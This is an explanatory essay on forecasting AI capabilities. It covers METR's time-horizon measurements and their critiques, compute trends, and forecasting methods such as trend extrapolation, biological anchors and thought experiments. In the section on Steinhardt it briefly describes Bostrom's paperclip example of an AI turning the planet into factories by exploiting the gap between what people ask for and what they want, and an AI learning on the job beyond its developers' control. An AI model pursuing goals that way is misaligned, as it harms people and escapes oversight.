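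Each AI agent then attempts each task about six to eight times, and METR marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. Some tasks are close variants of one another, so METR gives each task in a family of n variants a weight of 1/√n. METR then fits its logistic curve to each model's results. The model's horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

Finally, METR takes the models that were the best available when they came out and fits a straight line through the logarithms of their horizons:

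log h = a + b × (release date)

If the logarithm on the left is natural, the doubling time is ln 2 divided by the slope b. The Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that the release dates enter only at this last step. The earlier steps do not push the points onto a line, so the exponential pattern is a finding rather than a product of the method.

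For models from 2019 to early 2025, the line accounted for at least 96% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. Kwa and colleagues also tried linear growth and a curve that reaches infinity at a fixed date, and both fitted poorly. They estimated a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. They trust the slope of the line more than any single model's horizon. If the tasks are unusually easy for AI, every model's horizon will be too long, which raises the whole line but barely changes its slope.

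### From GPT-4 to Claude Mythos Preview

In *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR (2026) expanded the set to 228 tasks and remeasured 14 of the models. The table gives some of these results and two later ones.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
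| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 (tested) | at least 16 hours |

The numbers are less exact than they look. The 95% interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 2 hours 50 minutes to more than 12 hours. METR calculated the first five values before its March 2026 correction, so the most recent of those five are somewhat too high. Changing the tasks raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, from a little over two hours on the old tasks.

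The doubling time depends on both the choice of tasks and the first year included.

| Models included | Doubling time, 170 old tasks | Doubling time, 228 new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

METR did not rerun the models from before 2023 on the new tasks, so the first row combines old and new measurements. The new tasks lowered the horizons of early models and raised those of recent ones, which made the line steeper.

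If the doubling time fell from seven months to three, growth was faster than exponential. But the estimate since 2024 rests on few models, and Kwa and colleagues had little confidence in an earlier version that used seven models. Later estimates are less extreme. The UK AI Security Institute, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), found a doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's 80% horizon, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) gives roughly four months. Both are close to the 131 days (about 4.3 months) that METR found for models since 2023.

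### Why METR distrusts values above 16 hours

METR warns on its website that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The main reason is a shortage of long tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take eight hours or more, and none takes more than 30 hours. METR timed people on only five of the 31 and estimated how long the others take.

When a model passes most of the long tasks, there is little data near its 50% point, and the fitted curve depends heavily on how the model does on much shorter tasks. In an analysis of its own modelling choices, METR (2026) changed every failure in Opus 4.6's record on tasks under 15 minutes into a success. The model's horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though its record had improved. Without the occasional failures on very easy tasks, the curve could drop more steeply, so it crossed 50% sooner.

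A few tasks can also change the result substantially. When METR excluded the tasks it had made public, Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of the difference came from a handful of research problems on which the model did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks.

Errors in METR's estimates of task length probably make the highest horizons too long. METR calculates that 80% of individual human attempts are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of its estimates are within a factor of four. The tasks that appear longest tend to be ones whose length it has overestimated. Correcting for this would lower the best models' horizons by about 30% according to one method, but METR cannot rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

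Researchers who extend the trend now have to decide how to treat the newest models. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), an October paper on the economics of software, follows METR's rule and excludes every model with a horizon above 16 hours. This avoids bad data but could create a false slowdown. If one new model had a horizon of 14 hours and another had 30, only the weaker one would count, and the fitted line would flatten. Nguyen and Fithian, also in October, describe METR's chart as ending with Mythos Preview in May 2026.

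### The same progress in points and in hours

Epoch AI builds its Capabilities Index with item response theory, a set of methods from exam design that jointly estimate each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty. METR expresses ability in human working time, while Epoch AI reports it in points. Nguyen and Fithian note that using points lets Epoch AI include many more benchmarks but makes the result harder to interpret.

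Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score was 125.8 in March 2023, for GPT-4, and 150 in August 2025, for GPT-5. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, according to Epoch AI's page on the model. The best score has risen by about 14 or 15 points a year since 2024. AI progress over roughly the same period looks linear in Epoch AI's unit and exponential in METR's.

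The two results are compatible. In METR's formula, a model's chance of success depends on the logarithm of its horizon, so each doubling of the horizon multiplies the odds of success on any task by the same factor. Since 80% horizons are about one-fifth as long as 50% horizons, the slope β is about 0.86, and the factor is 2^0.86, or about 1.8. One doubling therefore raises a 50% chance of success to 64%, and a 90% chance to 94%.

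*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* overlooks this when it treats AI as three times as capable if it can do tasks three times as long. If the horizon doubles every seven months, AI's chance of success on a given task rises from 50% to only about 74% in a year. The paper projects that AI in 2030 will be roughly 5,000 times as capable as GPT-4 and 200 times as capable as GPT-5. Those figures imply that GPT-5 is about 25 times as capable as GPT-4, but the paper also mentions a framework for measuring general intelligence on which GPT-5 scored only about twice as high.

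| Measure | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | GPT-5 divided by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's 50% time horizon | 3.5 minutes | 214 minutes | 61 |
| Framework for general intelligence | 27% | 57% | 2.1 |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 125.8 | 150 | 1.2 |

None of these ratios is the true one. The ratio for Epoch AI's index is the least meaningful, because the index has no natural zero. If Epoch AI subtracted 100 points from every score, GPT-5 would appear almost twice as capable as GPT-4, although neither model would have changed. Hours have a natural zero, so it makes sense to say that one model can do tasks twice as long as another can.

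A model with twice the time horizon isn't necessarily twice as useful. In *Clarifying limitations of time horizon*, METR (2026) argues that such a model might need human help half as often, but its failures would probably be more complicated and so take longer to fix.

### The reanalysis of October 2026

Nguyen and Fithian tested another assumption in METR's formula, that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. They replaced this straight-line relationship with one flexible curve for all 26 AI systems in their data. The curve was close to a straight line over most of its range but nearly flat between two and 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task was hardly more difficult for AI than a two-minute one.

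Equal multiples of the time horizon therefore differ in difficulty. Going from a three-minute horizon to 30 minutes was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models made the easier increase in 2023 and 2024, so METR's chart probably overstates progress in those years relative to later ones.

To check their curve, Nguyen and Fithian repeatedly hid a fifth of the task families, fitted their models to the rest and predicted the hidden results. Their models did better than a version of METR's method on all 12 scores. Most of the improvement came from systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. For the strongest systems, the methods produced nearly the same results, so the reanalysis gives little reason to revise the recent horizons.

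Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each system's ability without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these abilities were almost identical to the logarithms of METR's horizons. A steady rise in this ability, like the rise in Epoch AI's index, looks exponential when converted into hours. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth in hours, but they warn that the conversion could change again for tasks longer than 30 hours. If difficulty stopped rising with length there, horizons would rise sharply without any faster progress in ability, and if difficulty rose more steeply, horizons would appear to stall.

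### A sigmoid that put the turning point in the past

Ge and colleagues took METR's horizons for 15 leading models, the last of them GPT-5.1-Codex-Max from November 2025, and fitted the sigmoid

h = γ × σ(δ1 × d + δ2)

Here d is the release date, γ is the ceiling, and δ1 and δ2 set how steeply the curve rises and when. The best fit had its inflection point on 6 June 2025.

A sigmoid of this kind reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point. o3 and Grok 4, the models released on either side of that date, had horizons of 94 and 109 minutes on METR's old tasks. The ceiling must therefore have been about 190 to 220 minutes, or roughly three and a half hours.

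Later models went well past that ceiling. In December 2025, two months before Ge and colleagues' paper, METR measured Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes on the old tasks. The paper does not include that result, which was too uncertain to show that the ceiling had been passed, since its 95% interval went down to 1 hour 49 minutes. Opus 4.6 then reached 12 hours on the new tasks. Some models have longer horizons on the new tasks than on the old ones. GPT-5's rose by 55%, but raising the ceiling by the same percentage still leaves it under six hours. Opus 4.6 exceeds that raised ceiling even on the private tasks alone.

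Ge and colleagues' curve had seemed to fit past data much better than METR's exponential, with a typical error of about five minutes rather than 18. But an error measured in minutes depends mostly on the newest models, because a curve can be off by a large factor for a model with a short horizon and still miss by only a few minutes. For example, a sigmoid with this inflection point and a ceiling of 210 minutes, drawn through the result for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, gives GPT-4 a horizon of about six seconds, while METR had measured 5.4 minutes on the same tasks. METR fits its line to the logarithms of the horizons, so an error of a factor of two counts equally for every model.

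Ge and colleagues also proposed a model with two parts:

h = γ1 × base × (1 + γ2 × reasoning)

The first part is the ability of an ordinary language model. The second is the extra ability a model gains from being trained to reason step by step before answering, which OpenAI introduced with o1-preview in September 2024. Each part follows its own sigmoid, and γ1 and γ2 set how much each contributes. In their fit, base ability passed its inflection point in November 2024, and reasoning was projected to pass its own in June 2026. They argue that progress looked exponential because reasoning became the main source of gains as base ability slowed, and that progress will level off unless another breakthrough follows.

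Ge and colleagues prove that multiplying several sigmoids together gives growth that looks exponential at first and ends in a plateau. The growth rate depends on how many of the sigmoids are still growing, so it falls each time one levels off. METR's data instead show growth speeding up after 2024, which the model can explain only if a new sigmoid was added. Like Kurzweil, Ge and colleagues describe one method succeeding another, but they don't share his confidence that a successor will always arrive.

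The two-part model and METR's seven-month exponential gave nearly the same forecasts until July 2026, so results from early 2026 could not distinguish between them. Both forecasts were too low for that period. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one hour in February 2025, a seven-month doubling time predicts a little over three hours for February 2026, about a quarter of what METR measured for Opus 4.6. The forecasts differ after July, but METR's tasks are now too short to show which is right.

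These results count against particular curves but not against the possibility of a ceiling, because anyone can fit a new sigmoid with a later inflection point and a higher ceiling. Ge and colleagues described their work as a plausible alternative rather than a firm forecast.

### Why early data cannot locate a ceiling

Suppose the time horizon follows a sigmoid with ceiling L, and E is the value it would have if its early exponential growth had simply continued. For the standard sigmoid,

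h / E = 1 − h / L

The sigmoid is 1% below the exponential when the time horizon is 1% of the ceiling, and 10% below when it is 10% of the ceiling. METR's error for a single model is often a factor of two in either direction, and the sigmoid does not fall that far below the exponential until its inflection point. Comparing many models helps somewhat, because they share much of the error. Even so, a slowdown would be hard to see until it was well under way.

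The table starts from a horizon of 12 hours and assumes that the early growth rate is already known. Both ceilings are invented.

| Time elapsed, in early doubling times | Exponential | Sigmoid with a ceiling of 10,000 hours | Sigmoid with a ceiling of 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 hours | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| 3 | 96 hours | 95 hours | 52 hours |
| 6 | 768 hours | 714 hours | 90 hours |

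At the start, the curve with the lower ceiling is only 12% below the exponential that approximates its early growth, but after six doubling times the forecasts differ by a factor of more than eight.

Ge and colleagues write that METR had fitted a sigmoid and found an inflection point far in the future. The later version of METR's paper, which includes o3, doesn't make this claim. It says that without evidence that growth is levelling off, it is "essentially impossible to predict when or if it will plateau". It is also hard to tell whether growth is speeding up. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* reports that four kinds of curve, including one that speeds up and one that levels off, fit the data equally well but give very different forecasts.

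METR's paper also gives an argument for faster-than-exponential growth. An AGI that could do any task an expert can, however long, would have an infinite time horizon, so if anyone builds one, the horizon must at some point grow faster than any exponential. But the argument assumes that such a system is possible, and it gives no date for the faster growth.

### Criticisms of the tasks and METR's replies

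The most common criticism is that METR's tasks are unlike real work because they are self-contained, come with clear instructions and have results that a computer can score. To test how much this matters, METR rated its longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as a novel situation or a changing environment. Each additional point of messiness lowered the success rate by about eight percentage points, after accounting for task length.

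METR replies that progress was equally fast on messy tasks. Between January 2023 and May 2025, the success rate on tasks under an hour rose by 40 percentage points in both the messier and the cleaner group. This is good evidence about the tasks METR has, but their average messiness score was 3.2 out of 16 and none scored above 8. METR thinks writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15, so its data are weak evidence about work of that kind.

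Software may also be unrepresentative of other fields. METR found similar horizons in mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter when an AI had to operate a computer by looking at the screen. METR replies that the trends in other fields were also exponential. If horizons in every field double every seven months, a field with a horizon 40 to 100 times shorter is three to four years behind. That delay would matter a great deal to someone working in the field, but its horizon would still be growing at the same exponential rate.

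How long a task takes people can be a poor guide to how hard it is for AI. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out that AI struggles with some simple spatial problems but quickly does other tasks that would take people extremely long. The paper still regards METR's clear trend as a sign that the measure captures something real. Nguyen and Fithian cite research in which human time poorly predicted AI's success on a broad range of economically relevant tasks. METR itself cannot explain why, on a benchmark of freelance software jobs, a job's pay was unrelated to whether AI could do it.

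METR's choice of tasks may also be biased. It mostly builds tasks that current models fail but that models might manage within a year or two. AI companies train their models on large numbers of automatically scored tasks, which may be more like METR's tasks than like ordinary jobs. METR concedes that this makes it hard to build a test that does not overstate real-world performance.

The second criticism is that the samples are small. METR replies that its horizons cover such a wide range that errors in a few tasks hardly affect the trend. Whether GPT-2's horizon in 2019 was half a second or three seconds makes little difference when o3 reached almost two hours. This argument holds for random errors, but not for errors that grow with task length. METR's Tom Cunningham has pointed out that the lengths of most of the long tasks are only estimates, so a consistent error in those estimates could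 distort the apparent acceleration of 2025. If Opus 4.5's horizon were half what METR reported, the doubling time between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5 would be about 180 days instead of 150.

SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of real software faults, shows how such a mistake can arise. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of only about 70 days on it. Annotators had estimated that the easiest repairs would take an engineer who knew the code under 15 minutes, which METR treated as 3.9 minutes. METR's contractors, who did not know the code, averaged 33 minutes each on four of these repairs. Underestimating how long easy tasks take makes weak models look weaker than they are, which exaggerates later progress.

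The third criticism is that a 50% success rate is too low to be useful. METR replies that the choice hardly affects the trend, since the 80% horizon doubled every 204 days and the 50% horizon every 207 days. METR's formula gives the 80% horizon as the 50% horizon multiplied by (1/4)^(1/β). If β is similar across models, the two horizons must grow at about the same rate, so METR admits that they are not fully independent measurements.

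METR also says that some jobs need success rates of 98% or more before automation is worthwhile. Measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, and nearly all of them would have to be free of mistakes. METR expects the trend at high reliability to be similar, but nobody has measured it.

### What drives the trend and could bend it

Kwa and colleagues estimate that the computing power used to train the most impressive language models grew at least 10,000-fold between GPT-2 and early 2025. Over the same period, the time horizon grew about 3,300-fold, from two seconds to 110 minutes. Computing power therefore doubled roughly 13 times and the horizon roughly 12 times. Algorithms and training data also improved, so this similarity doesn't prove that computing power caused the whole increase in the horizon. But if it caused much of the increase, the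 horizon will probably grow more slowly when computing power does.

Spending cannot keep growing at its present rate for long. In 2026 Tom's Hardware reported that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned capital spending of about $725 billion for the year, 77% more than in 2025. Another seven years of growth at that rate would bring the total to almost $40 trillion a year, more than the whole American economy produces now. Cheaper chips could keep computing power growing for longer than spending.

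Electricity and chips may set earlier limits. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity* (2026) puts the largest operating site, Colossus 2, at about 946 megawatts, close to the output of a large nuclear reactor. Doubling every year for five years would take a single site to about 30 gigawatts, roughly the average electricity use of the United Kingdom. Companies can spread the work over several sites and buy chips that do more calculations per watt. But power stations and chip factories take years to build, so a shortage of either could slow growth even if investors were willing to pay.

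Better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given result. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* reports that the size of the smallest model that can solve a difficult problem has halved every three months. Kwa and colleagues expect that limits on computing power will somewhat slow the growth of the time horizon, and that companies will partly make up for this by investing more in algorithms. It is unclear how much this will help, because researchers also need computing power to test new algorithms.

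Companies could also let each model use more computing power while it works. In METR's original tests, more than 80% of successful runs cost less than a tenth of what a human expert would have cost, so companies could have spent much more on each task and still paid less than for a human expert. However, most of the models stopped improving long before they reached METR's spending limits.

The faster growth since 2024 may have a temporary cause. It coincided with heavy use of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and developers reward it for success. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once this training uses a sizeable share of computing power. A company that uses 1% of its computing power for reinforcement learning can increase that amount fiftyfold by shifting resources from elsewhere. Once the share is 50%, shifting resources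 can at most double the amount, and after that the computing power for reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as the total.

The data show no such slowdown yet. Opus 4.6's horizon in February 2026 was about twice that of Opus 4.5, released three months earlier, and Epoch AI's index rose by 17 points in the 13 months between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra. But the index reflects many kinds of ability, so it could keep rising even if progress on long tasks slowed.

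AI could also speed up its own development. Kwa and colleagues thought that once horizons reached tens of hours, AI would do a substantial part of AI research and development, which would shorten the time to a horizon of one working month. The best models' horizons are now close to tens of hours. METR's longest tasks take 30 hours, so its current chart might not show either the acceleration its researchers predicted or the slowdown Ge and colleagues expect.

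## Methods for reasoning about systems far beyond today's

METR's longest tasks take 30 hours, so describing an AI system that could do months of work requires going beyond the measurements. The obvious way is to extend the trend and estimate how wrong the result could be. Forecasters also reason from what the human brain can do, from thought experiments and from detailed stories about the future. Some of these methods have a track record, though mostly outside AI.

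### Error bars for a trend

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, measured how quickly trend forecasts go wrong, using the costs of 53 technologies from transistors to Japanese beer. If y(t) is the natural logarithm of a technology's cost in year t, their basic model is

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here μ is the average yearly change, which is negative when the cost falls, and n(t) is a random shock with standard deviation K. Solar modules had a μ of −0.10 and a K of 0.15, so their price fell by about 10% in an average year, but the change in a typical year differed from that average by around 15 percentage points.

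Statisticians call this a random walk with drift. Each shock changes the starting point for every later year, so shocks accumulate. By contrast, when METR fits a straight line to its time horizons, it assumes that each model's distance from the line has no effect on the next model.

A forecaster who uses Farmer and Lafond's model estimates μ from the last m yearly changes and extends it from the latest cost. The expected squared error in the logarithm of the cost, τ years ahead, is

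K² × (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The first τ in the last bracket comes from the accumulated shocks and would remain even if the forecaster knew the growth rate perfectly. The τ²/m comes from misjudging the growth rate, an error that repeats every year. The middle fraction accounts for the forecaster having to estimate K as well. With five yearly changes on record, the last bracket rises from 1.2 for a forecast one year ahead to 100 for one twenty years ahead. The typical error is the square root of the whole expression, so it grows about ninefold.

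To test the formula, Farmer and Lafond made forecasts from each possible past year, estimating the trend from the previous five yearly changes and projecting it up to 20 years ahead. They compared 6,391 such forecasts with real costs. The errors grew with the forecast span much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large. Farmer and Lafond attribute this to shocks coming in runs, so that a year of unusually fast progress tends to precede another. They added a parameter for this, and a value of 0.63 made the model match the errors at nearly every span, but they had chosen that value because it fitted best. Direct estimates from the individual technologies averaged only 0.25, which was too low to explain the errors.

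Forecasts up to 11 years ahead had no clear bias. Over longer spans, progress was slightly slower than the trend implied, though there was much less data. Forecasts improved as Farmer and Lafond used longer records, up to 16 yearly changes, the most they could properly test. This suggests that most of the technologies kept fairly stable growth rates for decades.

The sample makes trend forecasting look somewhat more reliable than it is. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen over the full record, including nuclear power, which had become more expensive. A forecaster in the past could not have known which ones to drop. The data also cover only costs, and nobody has run a similar test on dozens of measures of what machines can do.

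A forecaster could also plot progress against effort instead of time. Under Wright's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares forecasts from this law with forecasts based on dates alone, and finds that they mostly erred in the same direction and by similar amounts. The AI equivalent would be to plot time horizons against the computing power used in training. The two methods agree while that computing power grows exponentially. If its growth slows, a forecast based on dates will be too high, but one based on computing power could still be right.

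### Two years of growth from a 12-hour horizon

METR measured a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Suppose this figure is correct and one of four things happens next. In the last row, the horizon follows a sigmoid that levels off at 40 hours, an invented ceiling equal to one working week.

| Assumption | February 2027 | February 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 7 months | 39 hours | 130 hours |
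| Doubles every 4 months | 96 hours | 770 hours |
| Doubles every 89 days | 210 hours | 3,500 hours |
| Doubles every 4 months at first, then levels off at 40 hours | 31 hours | 39 hours |

A system with a horizon of 130 hours would succeed half the time on tasks that take a person about three working weeks. At 3,500 hours, the tasks would take almost two working years. Both forecasts start from the same measurement, assume exponential growth, and use doubling times from METR's data, so the 27-fold difference between them comes entirely from the choice of doubling time. The difference is about fivefold after one year and would be roughly 750-fold after four.

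The starting value matters much less. On METR's private tasks alone, Opus 4.6 had a horizon of a little over seven hours. Starting from that value would lower each of the three exponential forecasts by 40% at every date.

Farmer and Lafond's finding about long records supports using the seven-month doubling time, which is based on all the data since 2019, but forecasts made with it have recently been much too low. Their method estimates growth from only the first and last points of the chosen period. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to Opus 4.6, the horizon grew about 205-fold in 35 months, doubling about every four and a half months. Forecasters can't use their results to determine whether AI's growth rate has permanently changed, because their model assumes that each technology has only one growth rate.

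Their formula can still give a rough idea of the error around a single forecast. They found that technologies that improved faster also did so more erratically, with K equal to about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement. A seven-month doubling time gives a K of about 1. With seven years of data and a forecast two years ahead, and allowing for runs of good and bad years, the typical error would be a factor of almost seven in either direction. If the forecast is 130 hours, the actual value would then have about a two-thirds chance of falling between 19 and 870 hours.

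This calculation illustrates the method more than it gives an estimate. AI's time horizon has grown faster than any technology in Farmer and Lafond's sample improved, so the calculation extrapolates their relationship beyond its data. The range may also be too wide, since METR's points have stayed fairly close to a straight line. But it covers both the four-month doubling and the ceiling of 40 hours, so a forecaster who gave 130 hours without a range would be claiming far more knowledge than the record of past technologies supports.

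### Tasks that AI cannot do yet

In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, an essay published by Epoch AI, Erdil (2025) recommends choosing a method based on whether AI can already do the task. If AI does the task with some minimal competence, extrapolation is often the more reliable way to predict the rate of progress. If AI cannot do the task at all, there is little data to extrapolate from, so Erdil recommends working out what it would take in principle, using the human brain as proof that the task is possible.

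Erdil argues against relying on extrapolation by citing experts who described future AI as a better version of the AI around them. In a 2013 economics paper, Frey and Osborne wrote that computers could do only what programmers could specify in rules. Machine learning proved them wrong within a decade. Economists then described AI as a technology for cheap prediction, shortly before it began to write essays and draw pictures. The AI researcher Andrew Ng's 2016 table of what AI could and could not do omitted programming, mathematics, image generation and answering questions.

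Erdil makes the same criticism of the economist Daron Acemoglu, who estimated in 2024 that AI would raise economic output by about 0.7% over ten years. The calculation starts from the roughly 20% of American work, measured by wages, that language models could affect. About 23% of that, or 4.6% of all work, would be worth automating, and the cost of that work would fall by about 15%. Erdil thinks this is a reasonable estimate for slightly better language models, but not for AI ten years on, when most of the gains may come from tasks that nobody counted because AI could not yet do them.

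These examples show that people fail to imagine new abilities, but they provide little evidence about numerical extrapolation, because neither Frey and Osborne nor Ng extended a curve. Acemoglu's ten years have not passed, so his estimate may turn out to be close.

Numerical forecasts have a mixed record even for tasks at which AI already had some success. Forecasters predicted the 2025 score on RE-Bench almost exactly, but the score on MATH was hard to predict because it hardly moved for months and then rose sharply.

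Forecasts can also fail near the top of a scale. In Epoch AI's survey, the median forecast for SWE-bench Verified was about seven points too high. Epoch AI doubted that faulty problems had held the scores down, because it estimated that only 5% to 10% of the problems were faulty and at least one model had solved 87% of them all. But an OpenAI audit published in February 2026 found faulty tests in at least 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%, which makes it more plausible that faulty problems limited the scores.

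Erdil's calculation for tasks that AI cannot do starts from the estimate that a human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, which adds up to 10^24 operations over the billion or so seconds until a person turns 30. The largest AI training runs already exceed that total. AI developers therefore have enough computing power and, for most tasks, enough data, but they lack a learning algorithm as good as the brain's. Evolution produced one, and physical limits suggest that the process took less than the equivalent of 10^45 operations.

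Erdil assumes that AI companies had done between 10^26 and 10^30 operations in total by 2025, and that the total would grow 1,000-fold by 2030. If the right algorithm is equally likely to be found at any power of ten between the 2025 total and 10^45, growth of three powers of ten gives a 16% to 20% chance of finding it by 2030. Erdil halves this to allow for errors in the reasoning, which gives about a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030, but argues that the real figure should be significantly higher because developers have options that evolution lacked.

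The result depends heavily on the upper limit. With a starting point of 10^30, lowering the limit from 10^45 to 10^35 would raise the chance from 20% to 60%. Nobody knows how much computing evolution's search was equivalent to, and 10^45 is only an upper bound. The brain is good evidence that such an algorithm exists, but it gives little indication of when anyone will find it.

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report *Biological Anchors* is the best-known attempt to use this kind of reasoning to predict when AGI will arrive. She estimated in several ways how much computing power it would take to train an AGI, including one based on the human brain, and calculated when companies would be able to afford it. Her median estimate was the early 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that she was nearly right about spending and the price of chips, but expected better algorithms to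 make computing about 30% more effective each year, when the actual improvement was about 200%. Her 30% figure came mainly from one paper on image recognition, and she had written that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other part of the report.

In total, she expected effective computing power to grow about 3.6-fold a year, and it grew 10.7-fold. If AGI needed a trillion times the effective computing power of 2020, it would arrive in about 22 years at the slower rate and about 12 at the faster one. Misjudging the requirement by a factor of ten would move the date by only one or two years. Astral Codex Ten considers her date about 20 years too late, and cites a recalculation of a later version of the model that gives 2030. AGI has not arrived, so this compares her forecast only with current opinion.

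Cotra's largest known error was in estimating a trend, even though her method is famous for reasoning about brains. Erdil's 10% figure also relies on a trend, the 1,000-fold growth in computing. Reasoning from first principles can suggest how far AI has to go, but predicting when it will get there also requires an estimate of how fast it is improving.

Erdil's approach may be more useful for predicting the order in which abilities arrive. Evolution had hundreds of millions of years to improve vision and movement but very little time to improve scientific reasoning. Erdil concludes that AI will match humans in science before perception and movement, although some economists had treated scientific skill as protection against automation. METR's results fit this so far, since time horizons were far shorter for operating a computer by sight than for mathematics or software.

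### Thought experiments as a further anchor

In *Thought experiments provide a third anchor*, Steinhardt (2022) argued that forecasters should start from several "anchors", his term for classes of things that future AI might resemble. One reason to use several is to counter the psychological bias also called anchoring, since a forecaster who starts from different places is less likely to stay close to any one of them.

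Forecasts of future AI usually start from present-day AI. Steinhardt thinks this is a good start but misses abilities that appear only at larger scales. His post *Future ML systems will be qualitatively different* gives examples from machine learning (ML), including an experiment in which researchers trained neural networks on simple mathematical problems. After 1,000 steps, the networks answered every training example correctly and almost every new one wrongly. After about 100,000 steps, their scores on new examples suddenly began to rise, and by a million steps they were nearly perfect. Anyone extrapolating from the early scores would have predicted that the networks would never learn to solve new examples.

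Steinhardt dated four such changes to about 1995, 2015, 2020 and 2021, and concluded that trends in AI would break more and more often. He admitted that he might have remembered recent examples more easily than older ones, and offered to bet on his conclusion. Since then, broad measures have moved more smoothly than he expected. Astral Codex Ten counts only two real kinks in AI trends so far, one in the size of training runs around 2010 and one in time horizons around 2024. New abilities can keep appearing while an average over many tasks rises steadily, so Steinhardt may be right about individual abilities but wrong about the trends.

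His second anchor is humans. A forecaster lists things that people do well and AI does badly, and expects future systems to do them well. This captures abilities that no current trend shows, but people who use it are tempted to assume that machines will also share human motives and weaknesses.

Steinhardt's third anchor is to imagine AI as a perfect optimiser, a system that finds the best possible way to achieve whatever goal it has. In an example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, an AI asked to make paperclips turns the whole planet into paperclip factories. Nobody expects this to happen literally, but the example draws attention to the difference between what people ask for and what they want, which a weak system has little power to exploit. It also leaves out almost everything known about real neural networks, and Steinhardt thinks this makes people who rely on it too pessimistic.

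He prefers thought experiments that change one feature of present systems and follow the consequences. In one, an AI system does most of its learning while it works, from what it reads and tries, instead of during training. Its developers would have less control over its behaviour, because they would have shaped only a small part of what it learned. The change could also come suddenly, since this kind of learning is much faster than training. Because the assumption is explicit, a reader can check whether it is coming true and whether the conclusion follows from it.

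*Anchor weights for ML* expresses Steinhardt's preferences as numerical weights: 4 for current AI, 3 for complex systems such as brains and economies, 2 for thought experiments, and only 0.3 for humans, because humans are a single example. He would accept twice as much weight on thought experiments as on current AI, but considers a ratio of five to one in either direction indefensible. These are personal judgments that nobody has tested. When a reader asked for evidence that philosophical reasoning had predicted AI better than data had, Steinhardt replied that each approach had its own strengths, and did not give a list of successes.

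He thinks thought experiments are good for raising large issues but bad for details. Early ones, for example, imagined one AI far more powerful than any other technology, while he expects many systems with a continuous range of abilities. *More Is Different for AI*, which introduces the series of posts, adds that well-chosen experiments on current systems can reveal a lot about future ones. In *What will GPT-2030 look like?* (2023), written after GPT-4's abilities had surprised many people, he forecast the properties of large AI models in 2030.

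### Scenarios and the pull of detail

A scenario is a thought experiment with dates and characters. Writing one forces the author to check whether separate forecasts fit together. For instance, if AI writes most software by a certain month, there must be enough data centres to run it by then. A detailed scenario also gives critics many claims to check. The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, reviews the scenario's numbers and narrative in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. The group judged that growth in computing power was mostly on pace, but that the size of the largest training run might not be. As far as it could tell, no company had done a training run much larger than the one for GPT-4.5, which was released in February 2025, but it was very unsure because companies reveal so little.

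Adding detail to a story makes it more convincing but less likely. A story with ten independent steps, each 80% likely, has an 11% chance of happening exactly as told. Imagining an outcome can make it seem more likely, even without a detailed story. Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, asked 97 students before the 1976 American presidential election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Students who imagined Carter winning thought his victory was more likely than students who imagined Ford winning did.

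In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a successful college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would be invited to a major end-of-season game, but they did not predict a better win-loss record. Also asking students to explain the imagined event made no difference in either experiment. Carroll attributed the effect to availability, because an event that people have just imagined comes to mind more easily. A vivid picture of a million tireless AI researchers could likewise make that future seem more likely, although nobody seems to have tested this.

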